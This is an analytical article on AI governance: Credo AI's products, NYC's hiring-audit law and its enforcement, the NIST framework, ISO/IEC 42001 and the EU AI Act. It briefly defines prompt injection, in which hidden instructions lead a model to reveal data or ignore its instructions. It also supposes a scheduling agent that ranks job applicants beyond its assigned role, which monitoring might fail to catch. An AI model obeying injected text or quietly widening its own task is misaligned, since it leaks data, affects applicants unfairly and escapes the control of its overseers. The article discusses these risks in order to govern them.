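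Three years after the portal's launch, 40.7% of the 371 senior leaders in Credo AI's survey named third-party AI as their biggest governance challenge, according to Sanders. That supports Shattuck's decision to focus on the problem. The survey didn't compare how well companies with and without a vendor portal manage it.

### Guardrails for generative AI

In her May 2023 announcement of GenAI Guardrails, Credo AI's product for generative AI, Shattuck named five risks:

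- false statements that look like real information
- biased, toxic or otherwise harmful output
- leaks of personal data or company secrets
- output that infringes somebody else's intellectual property
- prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads, so that it reveals data or ignores its original instructions

She divided a generative AI system into infrastructure, model and application layers, each of which can have controls. Filters on inputs and outputs belong in the application layer. A company can use the infrastructure layer to keep a model away from sensitive data or stop prompts from leaving its network. She gave no example for the model layer, where a company that rents its model has the least power.

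These controls suit some risks better than others. A filter can look for a customer's account number, but it may not be able to tell a false sentence from a true one, so a company that needs accurate answers also has to check them against a reliable source. Keeping prompts inside the network protects the company's secrets but does not keep copyrighted text out of the output. The product also included policy packs for text, code and image generation, a dashboard of employees' use, and a protected environment for experiments.

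By June 2024 Credo AI had a library of nearly 700 risk scenarios and corresponding controls. Shattuck and Stewart (2024) wrote in *Announcing the World's Largest GenAI Risk and Controls Library* that more than 400 of the controls were new and specific to generative AI, and that the company had drawn on NIST's draft generative AI profile. Credo AI's software recommends entries from the library for each use case.

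Shattuck and Stewart claimed that a larger library lets the software recommend risks and controls more quickly and accurately. A larger library is more likely to contain the right control, but it also gives the software more irrelevant ones to suggest. If the software proposes 40 controls and only eight matter, its precision is 0.2, and a busy team may stop reading the recommendations. Shattuck and Stewart gave no figures on how often the recommendations were right.

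That September, Credo AI added a registry of vendors, prefilled with information on companies such as OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic. Credo AI advertised it as a way to "greenlight entire AI vendors," which is in some tension with the argument Shattuck and colleagues had made three months earlier. A company that approves OpenAI as a supplier still has to decide whether GPT-4 should help with diagnoses. The two approaches are compatible if vendor approval covers only what is the same in every use, such as how the vendor stores data, and each use case still gets its own review.

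### Agents that choose their own steps

Shattuck and Stewart also pointed out that an insurance company's chatbot faces different risks depending on the policy, the claim and the customer. A single registry entry for "customer chatbot" therefore covers conversations with different risks. This problem is greater with AI agents, which pursue a goal over many steps and choose the steps themselves.

Suppose an employer registers an agent that schedules job interviews and classifies it as low-risk. One week there are 60 applicants for ten free slots, so the agent reads the CVs, ranks the applicants and invites the top ten. It is now selecting people for jobs, which is a high-risk use, although the employer described it honestly and nobody has changed the model. Intake would not have caught this. The monitoring covered in Shattuck's 2023 webinar might have, but only if somebody had checked whom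 the agent invited.

An employer could deal with this by registering what an agent can do as well as what it is for. The entry would list the data the agent can read, the tools it can use and the actions that need a person's approval. The employer would set the level of scrutiny by the most serious thing the agent could do. If the scheduling agent had no access to CVs, it couldn't rank people by them. Any new permission would trigger another review.

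NIST is also trying to fit agents into a scheme of use cases. Its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* project adapts its existing security controls. The project got this name in October 2026, after an executive order replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in federal usage. NIST plans separate guidance for single agents and groups of agents. The plans concern security, so an employer would need other controls to prevent unfair selection.

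Credo AI also sells products for agents, though this later work should not be credited to Shattuck. Its *Enterprise AI Governance Platform* promises a single record of every model, vendor and agent, and the software review site G2 lists a separate registry for agents and a tool that finds unapproved AI. Credo AI now also promotes continuous monitoring over "static checklists." This is sensible for systems whose behaviour can change between tasks, but the company's marketing gives no evidence of how reliably the monitoring catches agents that act outside their intended use. Monitoring would also still require a description of that use to compare the agent's behaviour with. The employer's software could log that the scheduling agent had ranked 60 applicants, but it would have no basis for raising an alarm unless somebody had recorded that the agent's job was only to book interviews.

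## Applying the method to laws and standards

Once a company has recorded what a system is for, it can work out which laws and standards apply. In Shattuck's process, many of the requirements that a team agrees on during alignment come from these laws and standards, and Credo AI sells them to customers as policy packs. While she worked there, the company built products around a New York City law, NIST's voluntary framework, the ISO/IEC 42001 standard and the EU AI Act. None of the four sets a minimum fairness score for hiring tools, so the employer or its vendor has to choose one.

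### New York City's hiring law

Local Law 144 is the narrowest of the four. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, employers and employment agencies may not use an automated hiring or promotion tool unless it has had a bias audit within the past year. They must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates. An independent auditor calculates the impact ratio, the law's name for the demographic parity ratio, by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. *Auditing Work* (2024) points out that the law sets no minimum ratio and does not require employers to stop using a tool with a bad result.

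Some tools score applicants instead of selecting them. For these, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median, which can miss a disparity among the highest scorers. Suppose a tool scores 100 men and 100 women, and half of each group score above the median. The ratio in the audit is 1.0. If the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers and 15 of them are men, it selects 5% of the women and 15% of the men, a ratio of 0.33.

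Shattuck spoke about the law while the city was still writing the detailed rules. In Credo AI's *NYC Bias Audit* (2022), a webinar on 1 December, she joined Singh and Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy to explain what employers and vendors should do before 15 April 2023. On 26 January she discussed changes to the draft rules with Hickok, Aldana and Shea Brown, whose company BABL AI later conducted audits under the law. Credo AI warned in its announcement that the law left many details undefined. The announcements list the topics and speakers but include none of Shattuck's remarks.

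The details changed. The city adopted its final rules in April 2023 and began enforcing them on 5 July. One auditor interviewed for *Auditing Work* said a late switch from the average score to the median caused delays and extra work. A company that had turned the law into requirements in January would have had to revise them.

Credo AI had a policy pack for the law by March 2023, when Shattuck used it to illustrate the vendor portal. A pack that follows the law closely can check that the auditor is independent, the audit is recent, the summary is online and candidates have received notice. A tool with an impact ratio of 0.5 could pass all of these checks, so an employer following Shattuck's process would have to add its own minimum ratio.

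### What employers published

The law is a partial test of Shattuck's argument that transparency should come before standards. It is designed to make hiring tools fairer through published results, informed jobseekers and employers' concern for their reputations.

For *Auditing Work*, researchers searched for published audits during the first six months and found only 19, in a city with many thousands of employers. Five came from vendors, which the law does not cover. A missing audit doesn't prove a violation, because the law applies only to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgment. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a tool meets that test if the employer relies on it alone, gives its output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a human conclusion. An employer that says its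 recruiters give the score and the CV equal weight can treat the tool as exempt.

The same researchers interviewed 16 experts and practitioners between July and December 2023. Auditors described vendors who resisted handing over data. One said the city's guidance on sampling was so loose that an auditor acting in bad faith "could very easily pick rows that would give stellar results." Another had a client that lacked data on applicants' gender and assumed an even split. Some employers had their own staff do the audit, arguing that another department counted as independent. One auditor credited the law with leading clients to think about Responsible AI and to document their systems, which Shattuck's process also requires. The interviews cover only the law's first months, and some auditors with published audits declined to take part.

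*Auditing the Audits*, a 2025 conference paper by Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, examined all the published audits they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports. They found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. None of the low ratios came from comparisons by sex alone. A low ratio doesn't necessarily mean that a tool discriminates, because an audit can cover seven racial and ethnic groups, each split by sex, and a small group can fall below 0.8 by chance.

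A bigger problem is that 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far the missing people could change each result. If a group has *n* known applicants, of whom the tool selected *s*, and *x* applicants of unknown group, then the group's true selection rate lies between these limits:

s / (n + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x) / (n + x)

The lower limit is the result if all the unknown applicants belong to the group and the tool rejected them all, and the upper limit is the result if they all belong to the group and it selected them all. The invented hiring tool from earlier selected 41 of 200 women and 50 of 200 men, a ratio of 0.82. If another 40 applicants had not stated their sex, the women's rate could range from 41/240 to 81/240 and, with the men's rate held at 0.25, the ratio could range from 0.68 to 1.35.

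By this method, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is extreme, because the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they instead divided the missing applicants among the groups in the same proportions as the known applicants, the figure fell to 28%. Even 28% is high enough that a buyer should ask how many applicants an audit left out.

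Some audits contained little information about the tool. The law lets auditors use test data when there isn't enough from real applicants, and 16% of the reports did so. In some of them, the auditor had generated applicants' scores with a random number function, so the audit couldn't measure how the tool treats anyone.

The law also lets auditors pool data from different employers and jobs. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted reports on tools from the vendor HireVue, and the reports seemed to share some results. In 62% of all the audits, Gerchick and colleagues could not tell which job the tool was for.

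Pooling can conceal the kind of disparity that researchers found at pymetrics. Bommasani and colleagues argue that pooled ratios are at best an incomplete test of a vendor that serves many employers, because the federal guidance was meant for judging one employer at a time. Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, gave an example to Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*: a model that selects too many people from one group for warehouse jobs and too few for finance jobs. With invented numbers, and 100 applicants from each group for each job:

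| | Black applicants selected | White applicants selected | Ratio of Black to white rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse job | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 1.5 |
| Finance job | 20 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.5 |
| Both jobs pooled | 80 of 200 | 80 of 200 | 1.0 |

An employer that used the model only for finance jobs could post the pooled result and comply with the law. It could still face a discrimination claim, since US employment law generally assesses each position separately. Bana said the hiring firm bears the legal risk. Vendors may also face risk, since Dunham reports that the judge in a discrimination case against the software company Workday has ruled that the company can be treated as an employer under federal law.

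### Enforcement in New York

The city did little to check compliance. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the department's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025. According to DLA Piper, the audit called that enforcement "ineffective." The department relied mainly on complaints, but 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's 311 hotline never reached the department. It reviewed published bias audits from 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set.

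Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department said it lacked resources and saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. The department agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to investigate why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations without them. Its claim about non-compliance therefore depends on a complaints system that failed most of the test callers. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting Group, which had conducted a fifth of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected and would gain business from stricter enforcement.

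These failures make the law a poor test of whether transparency can improve hiring tools. Shattuck wanted organizations to explain what they had chosen to measure and why, whereas the law prescribes the measure and requires no explanation. The record does support the narrower conclusion that few companies will publish results if they can decide for themselves whether the duty applies and nobody checks.

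Enforcement may become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a more aggressive department with a larger budget and a new analytics division under Sam Levine, its commissioner since early 2026. The law firm advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported in October that Levine's AI strategy emphasizes enforcing existing laws. If the department looks for violations itself, employers will need a record of why they decided a tool was exempt, and an AI registry is a sensible place to keep it.

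### The NIST framework

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, released in January 2023, covers AI of every kind and leaves far more to the organization than New York's law does. It has four functions, which Data Science & Engineering Experts' *NIST AI RMF 1.0 × Financial Services Implementation Guide* (2026) summarizes for banks and insurers. Three of them resemble steps that Shattuck had described two months before the release:

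| NIST function | What the organization does | Closest step in Shattuck's process |
|---|---|---|
| Govern | Sets policies, responsibilities and the level of risk it will accept | None |
| Map | Establishes the context and possible impacts before building or buying a system | Alignment |
| Measure | Tests the system with quantitative and qualitative measures | Assessment |
| Manage | Prioritizes and treats risks, monitors the system and responds to problems | Mitigation |

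The NIST framework has no separate function for Shattuck's translation step. Its govern function covers who has the final say on a launch, a question her post left open. NIST can't name that person, but a company that follows the framework should have done so before a dispute arises.

Shattuck presented the framework in Credo AI's *AI Risk Management 101* (2023), a webinar on 14 February, less than three weeks after its release. The other speakers were her colleague Evi Fuelle, Amanda Muller of the defence company Northrop Grumman, and Elham Tabassi, then chief of staff of NIST's Information Technology Laboratory. They were to cover the framework's purpose, its benefits and "tools to accelerate and demonstrate adoption," which Credo AI sells. Tabassi's participation shows that NIST was willing to explain its framework alongside a vendor, but not that it endorsed the vendor's software.

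NIST later added a profile for generative AI, AI 600-1. A profile applies the general framework to a particular technology or setting. This one identifies risks that generative AI creates or makes worse and suggests actions for managing them. NIST published a draft on 29 April 2024, with input from a working group of more than 2,500 members, including Credo AI.

In Credo AI's webinar *How NIST Pioneered GenAI Controls* on 27 June 2024, Shattuck discussed NIST's draft profile with Martin Stanley, who was listed under the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. In its published summary, Credo AI recommends applying controls to each use case, as Shattuck argued elsewhere, but doesn't quote her. The summary describes the April draft, and NIST issued the final profile that July, so the webinar isn't a suitable checklist for the final version.

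Credo AI used this material in its policy packs and controls library. A pack can include a reminder to set a risk tolerance, but it can't specify how many missed cancers are acceptable at a hospital.

Version 1.0 of the framework was still in use in October 2026, when Data Science & Engineering Experts last reviewed the sources for their guide. No financial regulator had made it a rule. The framework also has no internationally accepted certification, so a customer checking whether a company follows it has to examine the evidence or trust the company's claim.

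### What an ISO certificate covers

Organizations can be certified against ISO/IEC 42001, which sets requirements for a management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines by which an organization assesses its AI risks, reviews its own work and corrects mistakes. In *ISO 42001*, Sigman (2025) explains the certification procedure from the viewpoint of Schellman, the audit firm where he is a manager. Certification covers 38 controls on subjects such as impact assessment, data management and the life cycle of AI systems.

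1. In the first stage, which takes a day or two, the auditor reads the organization's policies and documents and judges whether it is ready.
2. In the second, over one to three weeks, the auditor interviews staff and gathers evidence that they follow the procedures.
3. If the organization has corrected any faults, it receives a certificate for three years. Shorter audits follow in the second and third years and cover a sample of the controls.

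The auditor checks how the organization manages AI and doesn't retest every model. Suppose an employer decides to accept any hiring tool with an impact ratio above 0.7. It records its reasons, finds that a tool scores 0.72 and has a senior manager review the result. The auditor might question the threshold, but the standard contains no figure to compare it with, so the employer could pass the audit with a tool that fails the four-fifths rule. A certificate therefore can't show that a particular model is safe.

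Sigman also says that certification does not guarantee compliance with AI laws. His warning is more credible because his firm sells the audits. He advises companies to use an accredited certification body, meaning one whose methods and staff have been reviewed by an outside organization. One organization claimed to be certified before the final standard was published.

Shattuck does not appear to have published a signed comment on ISO/IEC 42001. Her colleague Aldana wrote in April 2024 that the standard applies both to the organization and to each use case, and that it calls for evidence such as risk evaluations and impact assessments for each use case. In November 2023, Shattuck had co-signed a piece with a similar idea, in which Gamboa and colleagues wrote that AI governance must define requirements for individual systems as well as for the organization. The last of their five steps was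 "gaining certifiable recognition", but they did not name the standard, which appeared six weeks later.

In a post promoting its software, Credo AI wrote that customers "can immediately meet 45% of the standard's requirements." The same post describes the company as "automating most" of them, although 45% is less than half. Credo AI doesn't explain how it counted. Its main policy pack for the standard has 24 requirements, and 45% of 24 is 10.8, so the figure is either approximate or based on another list.

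It is also unclear what "meet" means. The post's examples include assigning responsibilities, enabling review by top management and establishing internal audits. Software can supply a form for each, but the customer still has to appoint the people, and the managers have to hold the review, which an auditor would ask them about in the second stage. Sigman recommends finishing internal audits and correcting the faults they reveal before the external audit begins, which nobody can do immediately. The 45% is more believable as the share of requirements for which Credo AI provides templates and records.

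### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act entered into force in August 2024. *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act* (Kaminski and Selbst, 2026) explains that the law is modelled on Europe's product safety rules and assigns AI systems to risk tiers. The Act bans a few practices outright, including social scoring and most emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, carry heavy duties. Chatbots and some other systems mainly have to disclose that they are AI, and most remaining uses have few obligations. General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, have separate rules.

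A company's duties also depend on its role. The vendor of a hiring tool is normally the provider. The Act as adopted in 2024 requires the provider to manage the tool's risks, prepare technical documentation and monitor the tool after selling it. The employer is the deployer and must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the tool and keep its logs. An employer that turns a purchased scheduling agent into a tool for ranking applicants can also take on the provider's duties. The tiers depend largely on what a system is for, which supports Shattuck's view that companies should govern each use case.

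There is almost no record of her own comments on the Act. The summary of her 2024 interview on AI with Maribel Lopez mentions that the two discussed it, but does not report what Shattuck said.

Credo AI began selling a readiness product for the EU AI Act in October 2023, before the EU had agreed on the text. Customers entered their use cases in the registry, received a list of requirements for each use case's expected risk category, and got a "readiness score." In its launch post, Credo AI quoted Singh, not Shattuck, and warned of fines of up to €40 million or 7% of a company's annual revenue. The final Act set the fixed amount at €35 million.

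Preparing early made sense for duties that were likely to remain after the negotiations, such as technical documentation. The score calls for more caution, because if it only counted completed requirements, a company that had met 19 of 20 would score 95% even if the missing one was human oversight of a tool that rejects job applicants.

By February 2025 Credo AI had replaced the general preparation with a process that followed the final law more closely. Rovilos and Gamboa (2025), in *Navigating the EU AI Act Regulatory Obligations One Step at a Time*, describe a questionnaire that establishes whether a use is prohibited or high-risk and which role the company has. The software then recommends policy packs from a set of five, which cover high-risk providers, high-risk deployers, technical documentation, transparency and general-purpose models. Shattuck is not a named author of the post, but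 this is her intake process with legal questions added, and it depends just as heavily on an accurate description of the use.

The bans took effect on 2 February 2025, along with a duty to make sure staff understand the AI they use. Obligations for general-purpose models followed on 2 August. In 2026 the EU changed the timetable for other parts of the Act through a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. Guides from 2025, including Rovilos and Gamboa's, give the old schedule, so companies should take their remaining deadlines from the amended law.

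The Act gives providers a presumption of conformity when they follow European harmonised standards that the EU has listed in its Official Journal. Authorities then presume that a system meets the legal requirements those standards cover. An international standard such as ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't qualify just because auditors can certify companies against it, so companies can't assume that a certificate will also satisfy the Act.

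Credo AI's *AI Governance* distinguishes standards for organizations from standards for products, which cover the design and safety of a particular system. ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard for organizations, while the Act's high-risk requirements apply to the system itself. A certified vendor would still have to show that the hiring tool it sells meets those requirements.
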